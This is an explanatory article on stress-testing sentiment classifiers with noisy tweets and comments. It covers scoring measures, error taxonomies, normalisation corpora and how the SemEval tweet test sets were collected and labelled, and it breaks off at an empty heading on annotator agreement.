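# Noisy User-Generated Text as a Stress Test for Sentiment Classifiers

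## What the test is and how it is scored

A sentiment classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of text expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Companies run these programs on reviews and customer messages, while political scientists, economists and market researchers run them on large numbers of social media posts to estimate how opinion on a subject divides. The best-known test sets consist of film reviews in mostly well-formed English, but a lot of the text that classifiers handle in practice is full of misspellings, dropped words, slang and strange punctuation. Text is called noisy when its spelling, grammar or formatting departs from the edited standard, by accident or by choice. Running a classifier on noisy text is a stress test because the text is harder than the usual benchmark in a known way.

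People can easily recognise both of the following as complaints, but they are hard for a program for different reasons. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) includes a review sentence objecting that a film "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". The spelling is perfect, but nearly all the opinion words are complimentary and one "doesn't" reverses them. *What to do about bad language on the internet* (Eisenstein, 2013) quotes a tweet by the comedian Sarah Silverman: "Boom! Ya ur website suxx bro". Its only opinion word, "suxx", is not in any ordinary dictionary.

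### The classifiers and the clean benchmarks

A lexicon classifier looks up each word in a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with positive or negative scores, and adds up the scores. A word-count classifier learns from labelled examples how strongly each word points to each label, and ignores word order. A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model, such as Google's BERT, trained further on labelled sentiment examples. A prompted model is a large language model that is given a written instruction to label the text, with no further training.

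Classifiers that count words work well on long documents, where they can rely on a few strong words like "awesome". Socher and colleagues noted that accuracy on single sentences had not passed 80% for several years, even with only two labels. Their network, which built up the meaning of a sentence phrase by phrase, reached 85.4%.

The data behind that result, 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, became one of the two clean-text benchmarks that matter most here. Three people rated every phrase in every sentence. The two-way version, SST-2, merges the strong and mild grades into positive and negative and drops the neutral sentences, which leaves 1,821 for testing, as *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017) describes. *GLUE* (2018), a suite of nine language-understanding tasks, includes SST-2.

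The other benchmark is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDb after the film site. It has 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with labels taken from the reviewers' own star ratings. According to the notes with Hugging Face's copy, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, ratings of 4 or less out of 10 count as negative and 7 or more as positive, and the labelled sets leave out everything in between. So neither benchmark contains any neutral texts, which matters a great deal for the scores.

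### Why evaluators turn to tweets

People do write tweets like Silverman's, and a classifier sold for monitoring social media has to handle them. Tweets also contain people's own errors, where and as often as they normally make them. Someone who inserts typos into clean reviews has to choose which words to damage and how often, and those choices can make a classifier look fragile or sturdy.

Convenience is another reason to test on tweets. Eisenstein points out that tweets are public by default and easy to collect in bulk, while text messages and emails are private. He also cites earlier work that found linguistic differences between tweets and both text messages and emails, so a result on Twitter may not hold for every kind of informal writing.

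Early evidence of the problem came from related tasks. Eisenstein cites a program for tagging parts of speech whose accuracy fell from 97% on Wall Street Journal text to 85% on Twitter, and a program for finding names whose score fell from 86 to 44. Spelling alone does not explain these drops, because tweets also differ from newspaper articles in topic, length, vocabulary and tone. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between a model's training data and its test data, and errors in the text are only one part of it.

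### Three distinctions

Natural errors are made by people in real writing, while synthetic errors are inserted into clean text by a program. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) used four kinds of synthetic error, which turn "noise" into "nosie" (two letters swapped), "nisoe" (the middle letters scrambled), "iones" (all the letters scrambled) or "noide" (a neighbouring key). They also collected real human errors from sources such as Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, and substituted them into clean sentences. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call this last kind hybrid, since people made the errors but a program placed them.

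The choice of error changes the result. One of Belinkov and Bisk's French-to-English systems scored 42.5 on clean text by BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation. It scored 17.4 with the human errors and 10.5 with the swaps. But the amount of noise also differed: the human errors replaced about 41% of the test words, while the swaps were applied to every word of four letters or more. Comparisons of "natural" and "synthetic" errors can easily confuse the type of error with the number of words affected.

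Errors can also be accidental or deliberate, and deliberate misspellings often carry meaning. Eisenstein reads Silverman's "bro" as part of a caricatured persona, and he cites work showing that stretched words such as "coooolllllll" tend to mark opinion. Normalisation, the rewriting of non-standard text into standard spelling and form, helps when it corrects a slip, but it may remove evidence a classifier needs when it changes "coooolllllll" to "cool".

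Finally, noise in the text is different from noise in the labels. A label is noisy if it is wrong or disputable, and even a flawlessly spelled review can have a noisy label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 1,310 suspicious labels among the 25,000 IMDb test reviews, then showed each flagged review to five crowd workers. In 725 cases, 2.9% of the whole set, fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the official label. A majority chose the opposite label in only 173 of those cases. In the other 552, no answer won a majority, so most of the 725 labels are disputable rather than plainly wrong.

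Label errors may be more common in tweets. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) re-examined 120 tweets from SemEval-2016, one round of a yearly research competition. Three of them read two more posts by each tweet's writer and judged 28 of the labels (23.3%) wrong. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 2.9%, because the annotators judged what the writer thought of the topic rather than what the single tweet expressed, and their guidelines allowed a neutral verdict that the original two-way labels did not. Still, some of the errors counted against classifiers on tweets are probably labeling errors.

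### The scores

Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct. It is the usual score on SST-2 and IMDb, where the positive and negative classes are about the same size.

The SemEval competition, which has supplied the most widely used tweet test sets, scores its systems differently, because its tweets carry three labels in unequal numbers. The score builds on two quantities, worked out separately for each label. For the positive label:

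- Precision: of the tweets that the classifier labelled positive, the share that really are positive.
- Recall: of the tweets that really are positive, the share that the classifier labelled positive.

F1 combines them into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The SemEval score is then the average of the F1 for positive and the F1 for negative:

SemEval score = (F1-positive + F1-negative) ÷ 2

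Both formulas are given in *SemEval-2013 Task 2* (Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues, 2019). The paper on the following year's round, *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2019), misprints the F1 formula with the sum on top and the product underneath, which would give a perfect classifier an F1 of 4 instead of 1.

A made-up example shows how the scores behave. Suppose a test set has 100 tweets, of which 40 are positive, 15 negative and 45 neutral. (The real 2013 test set had nearly this mix.) Classifier A rarely predicts neutral. A table of true labels against predicted ones is a confusion matrix:

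| True label | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Predicted neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 36 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| Negative | 2 | 12 | 1 | 15 |
| Neutral | 25 | 12 | 8 | 45 |
| Total | 63 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal and total 36 + 12 + 8 = 56, so accuracy is 56%. For the positive label, precision is 36/63 = 0.571 and recall is 36/40 = 0.900, which gives an F1 of 0.699. For the negative label, precision is 12/27 = 0.444 and recall is 12/15 = 0.800, which gives an F1 of 0.571. The SemEval score is the average of these two F1 scores, 0.635.

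That average doesn't include an F1 for the neutral label, so some teams in 2013 never predicted it. Neutral tweets still affect the score. Classifier A wrongly labelled 25 of them positive, which lowered its positive precision to 57%.

Removing the 45 neutral tweets, as the two-way version of the review data does with its neutral sentences, raises Classifier A's accuracy to 87% (48 of the remaining 55). A report that this classifier "falls from 87% to 56%" when it moves to tweets would be accurate, but none of the drop would be due to spelling.

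From 2017 the competition used average recall as its main measure and made the F1 average secondary. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019) defines average recall as the mean of the recalls for the three labels. For classifier A that is (0.900 + 0.800 + 0.178) ÷ 3 = 0.626. A classifier that gives every tweet the same label always scores 0.333, and one that guesses at random scores 0.333 on average.

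Classifier B leans the other way. It correctly labels 20 positive, 5 negative and 41 neutral tweets, and labels all the other positive and negative tweets neutral. Of the four neutral tweets it gets wrong, it labels three positive and one negative.

| Classifier | Accuracy | SemEval score | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rarely predicts neutral) | 56% | 0.635 | 0.626 |
| B (often predicts neutral) | 66% | 0.556 | 0.581 |
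| Neutral for every tweet | 45% | 0 | 0.333 |

B scores ten points higher than A on accuracy, but A scores higher on the other two measures. Both rankings are valid, so subtracting a SemEval score on tweets from an accuracy on reviews is not meaningful.

Accuracy and the SemEval score also depend on the mix of labels. In the 2017 English test set, about 19% of the tweets were positive, 32% negative and 48% neutral. If classifier A labeled each kind of tweet exactly as before, its accuracy on that mix would fall from 56% to 52% and its SemEval score from 0.635 to 0.613. Its average recall would stay at 0.626, which is the main argument for using average recall.

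### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Two further measures quantify how much noise lowers a classifier's performance. The first, accuracy drop, is accuracy on clean text minus accuracy on noisy text, in percentage points. If the clean and noisy texts come from different sources, such as reviews and tweets, the drop reflects all the differences between them, not just noise. Comparing clean and noisy versions of the same texts comes much closer to isolating the effect of the noise.

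The flip rate is the share of predictions that change when only the errors in the text change, so measuring it requires noisy and standard versions of the same text. For example, *A log-linear model for unsupervised text normalization* (Yang and Eisenstein, 2013) pairs the tweet "ya ur website suxx brah" with the standard version "yeah, your website sucks bro". If a classifier labels the standard version negative and the tweet neutral, that is one flip.

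The accuracy drop and the flip rate can differ a good deal, because flips from wrong to right can offset flips from right to wrong in the accuracy. Say a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean sentences right. After someone adds typos, 10 of its right answers turn wrong and 4 of its wrong answers turn right. Accuracy drops by only 6 points, but the flip rate is 14%. The accuracy drop can never be larger than the flip rate.

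The flip rate also needs no labels, so label noise cannot distort it. It does need pairs of texts that mean the same thing, which are not always easy to get. Eisenstein gives the example of "bro". If it is changed to "brother", the tweet might be addressed to a sibling or a monk. When a classifier's prediction flips on a pair like that, the flip may be correct.

Researchers have used these tools to gather four kinds of evidence. Training a classifier on reviews and testing it on tweets measures the total loss in accuracy from the move, without separating the effect of errors from that of other differences. Adding errors to clean text measures how much a particular kind of error lowers accuracy when nothing else changes. Correcting or removing the errors in real tweets measures how much accuracy recovers. Audits of products in use can show whether they label a message differently when it is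 written another way, and whose writing they handle worst.

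## The errors found in tweets and how common they are

About one word in four in English tweets is missing from a standard dictionary, compared with one in six in edited English. Baldwin, Cook and colleagues report these figures in *How Noisy Social Media Text, How Diffrnt Social Media Sources?* (2013). They collected two sets of a million tweets, from September 2011 and February 2012, along with YouTube comments, forum posts, blog posts and Wikipedia articles. For edited English they used the written part of the British National Corpus.

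Baldwin and his colleagues used a program to keep only the English documents, which made up less than half of each set of tweets. They then removed links, mentions, emoticons and any hashtags that were not part of a sentence, and looked up five million words from each source in a spelling checker's dictionary, ignoring capitals. Words not in the dictionary are called out-of-vocabulary words.

They also ran 4,000 sentences from each source through the English Resource Grammar, a large computer grammar that accepts a sentence only if its rules can build a structure for it. The grammar can apply strict or relaxed standards of capitalisation and punctuation.

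| Source | Words not in the dictionary | Sentences parsed under strict rules | Parsed only with case and punctuation relaxed | Not parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (September 2011) | 24.6% | 37.7% | 24.7% | 37.4% |
| YouTube comments | 19.8% | 40.2% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
| Forums | 18.1% | 38.0% | 26.2% | 35.6% |
| Blogs | 20.6% | 43.1% | 21.5% | 35.3% |
| Wikipedia | 19.0% | 53.2% | 20.4% | 26.2% |
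| British National Corpus | 16.9% | 50.4% | 26.2% | 23.2% |

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that judge whether texts are socially biased, still cites these figures, giving roughly a quarter of words for Twitter and 17% for edited English. They match the original study, which found a rate of 24.0% in its second set of tweets. But the figures count words missing from a dictionary, which is a poor measure of misspellings. In Wikipedia and the British National Corpus, most of the missing words are names. The Twitter rate is only seven or eight percentage points higher than the rate for edited English, and it fell by just two points when Baldwin's team replaced common slang and misspellings with their standard forms.

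The dictionary method also misses errors that spell another word. Eisenstein read a hundred tweets containing "wit" and a hundred containing "bout". Only one writer used "wit" in its dictionary sense, and none used "bout" that way. The rest meant "with" and "about".

Ryu's team also cite the 2013 paper for the finding that much social media text parses only when the rules on punctuation and capitalisation are relaxed. That is correct, but it is equally true of edited English. Relaxing the rules allowed another 24.7% of the tweet sentences to parse, and another 26.2% of those in the British National Corpus. The gap in parse rates between the two sources stayed at 13 or 14 points, so careless capitals and punctuation do not explain why tweets parse less often. Sentence fragments explain part of the gap. Among sentences that parsed under the strict rules, fragments outnumbered full sentences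 on Twitter, but the British National Corpus had three full sentences for every fragment.

To find out why parsing failed, Baldwin read 100 failed sentences from each source. On Twitter, 32 were ungrammatical, compared with 4 in the British National Corpus, where over half the failures came from gaps in the computer grammar itself. This suggests that about 12% of all tweet sentences are ungrammatical and fail to parse, compared with 1% of edited sentences. The samples are small, and the grammar probably parsed some ungrammatical sentences because it treated unknown words very flexibly.

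Tweets differ from newspapers in vocabulary even where the spelling is correct. Eisenstein counted pairs of neighbouring words and found that 63.9% of the pairs in a sample of tweets never occur in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news articles. The figure for David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest* was 55.5%.

### Kinds of error

*A Taxonomy for In-depth Evaluation of Normalization for User Generated Content*, by van der Goot, van Noord and van Noord, has the most detailed classification of non-standard words in tweets. It uses LexNorm2015, a corpus of tweets in which annotators had already rewritten non-standard words in standard form. One of the three researchers sorted the 1,204 different rewritings in the corpus's training set into 14 categories.

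| Category | Example from the corpus | Presumed origin |
|---|---|---|
| Typographical error | "spirite" for "spirit" | Unintentional |
| Missing apostrophe | "im" for "i'm" | Unintentional |
| Spelling error | "dieing" for "dying" | Unintentional |
| Split word | "pre order" for "preorder" | Unintentional |
| Merged words | "alot" for "a lot" | Unintentional |
| Phrasal abbreviation | "lol" for "laughing out loud" | Intentional |
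| Repetition | "soooo" for "so" | Intentional |
| Shortening, vowels dropped | "pls" for "please" | Intentional |
| Shortening, end dropped | "congrats" for "congratulations" | Intentional |
| Shortening, other | "smth" for "something" | Intentional |
| Phonetic transformation | "rizky" for "risky" | Intentional |
| Regular transformation | "foolin" for "fooling" | Intentional |
| Slang | "cuz" for "because" | Intentional |
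| Unknown | "putos" for "photos" | Unclear |

Most of the rewritten words were stretched, shortened or respelled on purpose, and about half of these were phonetic spellings. Phrasal abbreviations and missing apostrophes were the other common kinds. No category made up more than about 2% of the words in the corpus.

Typographical and spelling errors can look identical, so van der Goot and colleagues told annotators to ask whether the writer would repeat the error if they re-sent the message. If so, it is a spelling error. The rule follows a distinction in linguistics, described by Sperduti and Moreo, between errors caused by not knowing the correct form and mistakes caused by tiredness or carelessness.

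A second annotator categorized 150 of the rewritings and largely agreed with the first (a kappa of 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that the annotators guessed the writers' intentions correctly. The annotators gave each distinct rewriting a single category, so every "im" counts as a slip, even from people who never use apostrophes. British "favourite" counts as a spelling error because the corpus uses American forms.

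The 14 categories leave out anything that is not a rewriting of words. Al Sharou, Li and Specia (2021), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing*, propose a broader list. The main additions are these:

- Grammar: Senator Charles Grassley tweeted about a neighbour, "He help get undr control".
- Case and punctuation: the baseball manager Ozzie Guillen wrote of Michelle Obama, "she. look. great. congrats. to. her." Other writers use capitals or repeated exclamation marks for emphasis.
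- Hashtags: these can be part of the sentence, as in "love this #awesome view out of my window", or a tag on the end, as in "Swinging with the besties! #awesome".
- Mentions and links: a mention is an @ sign followed by a username, and a link is a web address. Neither is misspelled, but newspaper text has few of them.
- Emoji and emoticons: a smiley can show mood or mark a remark as a joke.
- Mixed languages: "努力ing" adds the English ending "-ing" to a Chinese word to mean "working hard".

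Links, mentions, emoticons and detached hashtags are common enough to distort a count of errors. Baldwin's team found that removing them cut the out-of-vocabulary rate on Twitter by about a third.

Al Sharou and her co-authors distinguish harmful noise, which damages the meaning or the program's performance or serves no purpose, from useful noise, which carries something the task needs. The same feature may be harmful in one application and useful in another. For sentiment classification, a row of exclamation marks is probably useful.

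### How many words annotators would change

A normalisation corpus pairs each non-standard word with a standard form, which makes it a better basis for counting non-standard words than a dictionary. But the counts depend heavily on the instructions given to annotators. Van der Goot and colleagues list five English corpora in which annotators changed from 3.3% to 28.7% of the words. The highest figure comes from a corpus whose rules also covered capitals and punctuation and let annotators add or delete words. The lowest comes from customer-support forums, where people write more formally. In LexNorm2015, whose guidelines encouraged annotators to be conservative, they changed 9.1% of the words and left "wifey" as it was, for example.

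Eisenstein pointed out that it is hard to say what the standard form of a word is. For example, "flvr" could become "flavor" or "flavour". One widely used corpus changes "ain" to "ain't" but not to "isn't". It leaves "imma" (I'm going to) unchanged because its rules allow only one-word replacements, so such words are left out of the count of errors.

The largest multilingual collection has the same difficulty. *MultiLexNorm* (2021) combined corpora in 12 languages and language mixtures, all in the Latin alphabet. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. In *Shared Task Announcement*, Bak (2026) invited teams to build normalisation systems for all 17.

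| Corpus | Share of words changed |
|---|---|
| Thai | 4.7% |
| English | 6.9% |
| Japanese | 7.0% |
| Korean | 7.5% |
| Indonesian-English mixture | 12.2% |
| Vietnamese | 16.0% |
| German | 18.0% |
| Dutch | 28.3% |
| Turkish | 37.0% |
| Indonesian | 47.5% |

The corpora in the table differ in source and annotation, so their error rates don't show that Indonesians misspell seven times as often as English speakers. The Indonesian words come from Instagram comments, and a separate corpus of tweets mixing Indonesian and English has a rate of only 12.2%. The Korean texts come from a discussion site, and the Vietnamese ones from platforms including Facebook and TikTok. The annotation of the three corpora with the highest rates also covers capital letters, unlike that of the English corpus.

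Even the English figure varies, with both 6.9% and 9.1% reported for the same corpus of 73,806 words. The most likely reason for the gap is a change in the rules, perhaps on whether to expand abbreviations like "lol". Van der Goot's team say benchmarks differ on this point.

Annotators working word by word change 7% to 12% of the words in English tweets when they leave capitals and punctuation alone. This range is a useful check on experiments that insert errors by program. Ryu and colleagues treat a setting of 0.3 in their typing-error program as closest to real user text, citing a finding that about a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling. At that setting, the program altered 25% to 29% of the words. That rate may suit text messages, but it is at least twice the rate in any of the word-by-word counts of English tweets.

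### Style, identity and the word "error"

Eisenstein thinks poor literacy and Twitter's length limit, two common explanations for non-standard spelling, account for little of it. He cites a study that found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who use non-standard vocabulary in text messages and those who do not. Another study found that students writing instant messages choose between formal and informal forms in a way that requires command of both.

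He used a million English tweets to test whether the length limit explains these shortenings. If people wrote "goin" to save space, the word should appear mostly in tweets close to the 140-character maximum of the time. But tweets with "goin" averaged 72 characters, and tweets with "going" averaged 83. The other four shortenings he checked also appeared in shorter messages than their standard forms. He concedes that the limit might still have encouraged the habit indirectly.

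Eisenstein explains much of this writing as a matter of style and identity. Some spellings transcribe regional or social speech, such as "finna" for "fixing to", and some abbreviations are closely tied to particular places and groups. The basketball player Shaquille O'Neal once tweeted "dats why pluto is pluto". Eisenstein assumes that O'Neal could have written "that's why Pluto is Pluto" and that it would have sounded like a lecture.

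The argument is convincing for forms that people repeat and share, but weaker for one-off slips such as Guillen's "whit" for "with". Equipment also matters. A study Eisenstein cites found that people tweeting from a web browser were more likely to drop vowels. Still, the taxonomy supports the argument, since most of the rewritten words fell into its intentional categories.

Sociolinguists object to the terms "errors" and "misspellings". As Sperduti and Moreo summarise their view, "misspelling" implies that the writer missed the correct form, but people may vary their spelling to express group identity, represent a dialect or avoid censorship, so there are only variations, not misspellings. O'Connor (2015) raised the question in a talk titled *Is a minority dialect "noisy text"?* at the main research workshop on noisy user-generated text. The workshop's 2024 proceedings still had "Noisy and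 User-generated Text" in the title, but Bak's 2026 announcement calls it the Workshop on Natural User-generated Text.

The objection matters for a stress test because counting "finna" and "spirite" as the same kind of error makes a classifier's failure on a dialect look like a failure on typos. The obvious remedy, correcting the text, would then rewrite the dialect.

### Error types in Bangla comments

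Most of the corpora above have no sentiment labels, but one Bangla dataset is labelled for both sentiment and noise. In *SentNoB*, Islam, Kar and colleagues collected public comments on news and videos and labelled them positive, negative or neutral. In *A Comparative Analysis of Noise Reduction Methods in Sentiment Analysis*, Elahi, Rahman and colleagues (2024) removed the duplicates, leaving 15,176 comments, and marked which of ten kinds of noise each one contained.

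| Type of noise | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed language | 6,267 | 41% |
| Punctuation error | 5,988 | 39% |
| Spelling error | 5,817 | 38% |
| Spacing error | 2,456 | 16% |
| Local (regional) word | 2,084 | 14% |
| Other | 1,263 | 8% |
| Word misuse | 661 | 4% |
| Missing word or context | 550 | 4% |
| Coined word | 549 | 4% |
| Wrong word order | 69 | 0.5% |

The paper writes the shares as fractions followed by a percent sign, so 41% appears as "0.410%". Its text ranks spelling second, but its table puts punctuation ahead of spelling. A comment can contain several kinds of noise, and the average is 1.7.

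These shares count comments instead of words, so they aren't directly comparable with the much lower shares for English tweets. If 7% of words were non-standard and scattered at random, about 71% of 17-word messages would contain at least one. Bangla may still be noisier, since Elahi and colleagues point out that phones and software lack an effective autocorrect for it. Their annotators agreed less closely (a kappa of 0.69) than van der Goot's. Their "local word" category also treats regional vocabulary as noise, which sociolinguists object to.

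### Frequency and effect

Error counts alone do not show whether the errors mislead a classifier. Names make up much of the out-of-vocabulary total, but most carry no sentiment. Van der Goot and colleagues leave to future work how much each category matters for particular tasks. The Bangla team tried correcting the comments automatically, which slightly lowered the sentiment scores.

How much a non-standard word affects classification depends on the word and the classifier. Of the four non-standard words in Silverman's tweet, a lexicon classifier can ignore "ya", "ur" and "bro", but it has to recognize "suxx".

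## How tweet sentiment test sets are collected and labelled

A test set needs enough tweets with words like "suxx" to reveal whether a classifier has trouble with them. SemEval ran a contest on tweet sentiment every year from 2013 to 2017, and the procedure the organisers set up for the first round shaped all the later ones.

### The 2013 procedure

When Nakov and colleagues planned the first round, existing collections of labelled tweets were small and private, covered only Spanish, or took their labels from emoticons and hashtags, so they built a new collection in five steps.

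1. They downloaded millions of tweets between January 2012 and January 2013 through Twitter's public API, the interface that lets programs request data from the site.
2. A program tuned to Twitter text found the names in those tweets. The organisers treated names that people mentioned often around a particular date as popular topics, and gathered tweets from the same period that mentioned them. The test tweets covered different topics from the training tweets and came from later dates.
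3. They looked up the words of each tweet in SentiWordNet, a sentiment lexicon that scores each sense of a word separately. A tweet stayed in only if at least one of its words had a sense with a positive or negative score above 0.3.
4. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each remaining tweet.
5. The label with the most votes won. If there was a tie, the organisers discarded the tweet.

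Nakov and colleagues used the lexicon filter to remove neutral tweets, because the classes were too unbalanced without it. They concede that filtering with an existing lexicon biases the data to some degree, but argue that the remaining tweets also contain opinion expressions that the lexicon lacks.

The workers earned three cents per task and needed at least 50 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 95%. Each worker marked the opinion words and phrases in the tweet, then judged the message as a whole. If a message was both positive and negative, the stronger sentiment decided the label. The organisers discarded careless answers, such as those that marked every word as an opinion.

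Workers could also label a message "objective", but they tended to confuse this with "neutral", so the organisers merged the two labels to avoid discarding some tweets. After the merger, five votes could tie only if two labels got two votes each and a third got one. Every tweet kept after a full vote therefore had at least three votes for its label.

| Part of the 2013 data | Positive | Negative | Neutral or objective | Total | Average worker's accuracy |
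|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tweets | 3,662 | 1,466 | 4,600 | 9,728 | 82.7% |
| Development tweets | 575 | 340 | 739 | 1,654 | 78.4% |
| Test tweets | 1,573 | 601 | 1,640 | 3,814 | 76.9% |
| Test text messages | 492 | 394 | 1,208 | 2,094 | 77.6% |

A worker's accuracy here is how often their label matched the winning one. The 76.9% accuracy on the test tweets means that, on average, about 3.8 of the five votes matched the winning label. This figure is inflated because each worker's own vote helped choose the winner and the most disputed tweets had already been removed.

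Nakov, Ritter and colleagues (2016) report in *SemEval-2016 Task 4* that the earlier rounds discarded about 50% of tweets because no label won a majority. Ties alone can hardly explain that figure, because five workers choosing at random among three labels would fail to produce a majority only 37% of the time. The figure may also count tweets that lacked a majority before "objective" and "neutral" were merged, or tweets that lost some of their votes to the checks for careless work.

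### The rounds from 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the organisers collected new test tweets in the same way and added a small set with the hashtag #sarcasm. Rosenthal and colleagues hid the hashtag from the workers and asked them whether each tweet was definitely, probably or not sarcastic. One example thanks a manager for a Sunday shift, which is negative only to a reader who notices the sarcasm. Of the 86 tweets labelled as whole messages, 40 were marked negative, 33 positive and 13 neutral. Some of the 33 may be complaints whose sarcasm the workers missed.

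For the 2016 round, the organisers kept the lexicon filter but replaced the three labels with five grades, from highly negative to highly positive. They also checked the topics by hand and dropped ambiguous ones such as "Barcelona", which could be the city or the football club. For the test tweets they moved to CrowdFlower, another marketplace, because it let them mix in hidden tests, which are tweets whose labels they already knew, to find and exclude unreliable workers. Most of the hidden tests were tweets on which the Mechanical Turk workers had agreed strongly.

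The organisers also stopped discarding disputed tweets. If three of the five workers chose the same grade, the tweet received that grade. Otherwise the organisers converted the grades to numbers from −2 to +2, took the average and rounded it. Averages tend to fall near zero, so they moved the cut-off between neutral and positive from 0.5 to 0.4, and the one between neutral and negative from −0.5 to −0.4.

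Suppose five workers give a tweet +2, +1, 0, 0 and −1. No three agree, and the average is 0.4. Ordinary rounding would make the tweet neutral, but the lower cut-off makes it positive. Only two of the five workers thought it was positive. (Averages of five whole-number votes are multiples of 0.2, so the new cut-off has an effect only if 0.4 itself rounds up.) Under the 2013 rules, these votes would count as two positive, two neutral and one negative, and the organisers would have discarded the tweet.

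The 2016 test set has 20,632 tweets. All five workers agreed on 2,760 of them (13%), and another 9,944 (48%) had a majority grade. The organisers averaged the grades for the other 7,928 (38%). Not all of those tweets are ambiguous, since grades of +2, +2, +1, +1 and 0 are also averaged even though four of the five workers found the tweet positive.

For 2017, Rosenthal and colleagues picked topics that were trending on Twitter, removed near-duplicate tweets and kept topics that still had at least 100. At least five CrowdFlower workers labelled each tweet on the five-point scale, again with hidden tests. The rules for combining votes did not change. The description of the 2017 collection does not mention a lexicon filter.

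| Test set | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Total | Tweets without a majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,573 | 601 | 1,640 | 3,814 | Discarded |
| 2014 | 982 | 202 | 669 | 1,853 | Discarded |
| 2015 | 1,040 | 365 | 987 | 2,392 | Discarded |
| 2016 | 7,059 | 3,231 | 10,342 | 20,632 | Averaged |
| 2017 | 2,375 | 3,972 | 5,937 | 12,284 | Averaged |

The neutral share was 50% in 2016 and 48% in 2017, the two rounds that kept disputed tweets, compared with 36% to 43% in earlier rounds. Averaging the labels probably contributed to the increase, but the topics and the workers also changed.

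### What the selection leaves out

The lexicon filter probably removes tweets whose only opinion word is misspelled. The organisers didn't measure this, but they describe no step that corrects spelling before the lookup, so a word like "suxx" can count as an opinion word only if the lexicon lists it. Silverman's tweet would get in only if one of its other words had a sense above 0.3. The name search in step two is also likely to miss tweets that misspell the name.

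How many tweets this rule removes depends on their length. A tweet needs only one correctly spelled opinion word to pass, and tweets in the 2013 data averaged about 25 words. A word counts if any of its senses qualifies, even one the writer did not mean. The rule would therefore usually keep a long tweet full of misspellings, but often remove a short one whose only opinion word is respelled.

The lengths of the tweets fit this account. The 2013 tweets were about 120 characters long on average, much longer than the tweets with "going" or "goin" in Eisenstein's sample. The comparison is rough because Eisenstein picked tweets that contained particular words. Still, tweets that must include both a famous name and an opinion word will tend to be long, and shortened spellings are more common in short tweets.

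The filter also makes the test harder for reasons unrelated to spelling. It applied to neutral tweets too, so every neutral tweet in a filtered set contains a word with at least one opinionated sense. For example, the organisers showed workers the sample tweet "Will you make me smile or just bring me sorrow?", whose correct label is neutral. A lexicon classifier is likely to find an opinion in it. Such cases may explain some of the accuracy that these classifiers lose on SemEval tweets.

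The SemEval sets represent what people write about celebrities, companies and the news better than they represent Twitter as a whole. *On Assessing the Sentiment of General Tweets* examined tweets drawn at random from Twitter's stream and found that most were not about any popular topic and many had no sentiment word. One of its examples, "Math exam tomorrow is going to kick my butt", is clearly a complaint, but it mentions no popular topic, so the SemEval procedure would not have collected it.

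The time of sampling can also matter. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) describes a project on environmental tweets that labelled only a sample from the early phase of collection. On a scale from −1 to +1, the labelled sample averaged −0.137, while the classifier trained on it gave an average of +0.015 for all three million tweets. The classifier was not very accurate, so the second average is uncertain, but Mozetič and colleagues concluded that the early sample was not representative.

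### Labels taken from smileys

Human labelling is slow and expensive. In a 2009 Stanford course project, Go, Bhayani and Huang instead used distant supervision, in which an automatic signal replaces the human judge. They collected tweets with emoticons and labelled those with a happy face positive and those with a sad face negative. They then deleted the emoticons so that a classifier couldn't learn to look for them.

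Sentiment140 has 1,600,000 training tweets and 498 test tweets, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Its training set is more than 160 times the size of SemEval's from 2013.

Labelling tweets by their smileys is useful for studying misspellings because it works whatever the spelling. A tweet reading "ur website suxx" with a sad face enters the dataset as easily as a correctly spelled complaint. necromuralist's *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*, a set of reading notes on the project, lists slang and non-standard spelling among the differences that Go's team saw between tweets and texts such as film reviews.

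Labels taken from emoticons are much less reliable than human ones. In a study with live users, Boia, Faltings and colleagues found that an emoticon's sentiment agrees substantially with the sentiment of the whole tweet, but agrees with the sentiment of the accompanying text only slightly better than chance. Writers often use an emoticon to add a feeling that the words do not express. If someone writes "on my way to work" with a sad face, deleting the face leaves a neutral statement with a negative label, and the classifier learns that "work" is a negative word.

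Sentiment140's method also can't produce neutral examples, because a tweet without a smiley is not necessarily neutral. These faults matter less in training, where a huge number of examples can make up for many bad labels. *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations* (Felbo, Mislove and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to 64 emojis and 1,246 million tweets. In a test set, though, a wrong label turns a correct prediction into an error, which makes smiley labels a poor basis for a stress test.

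### How often annotators agree

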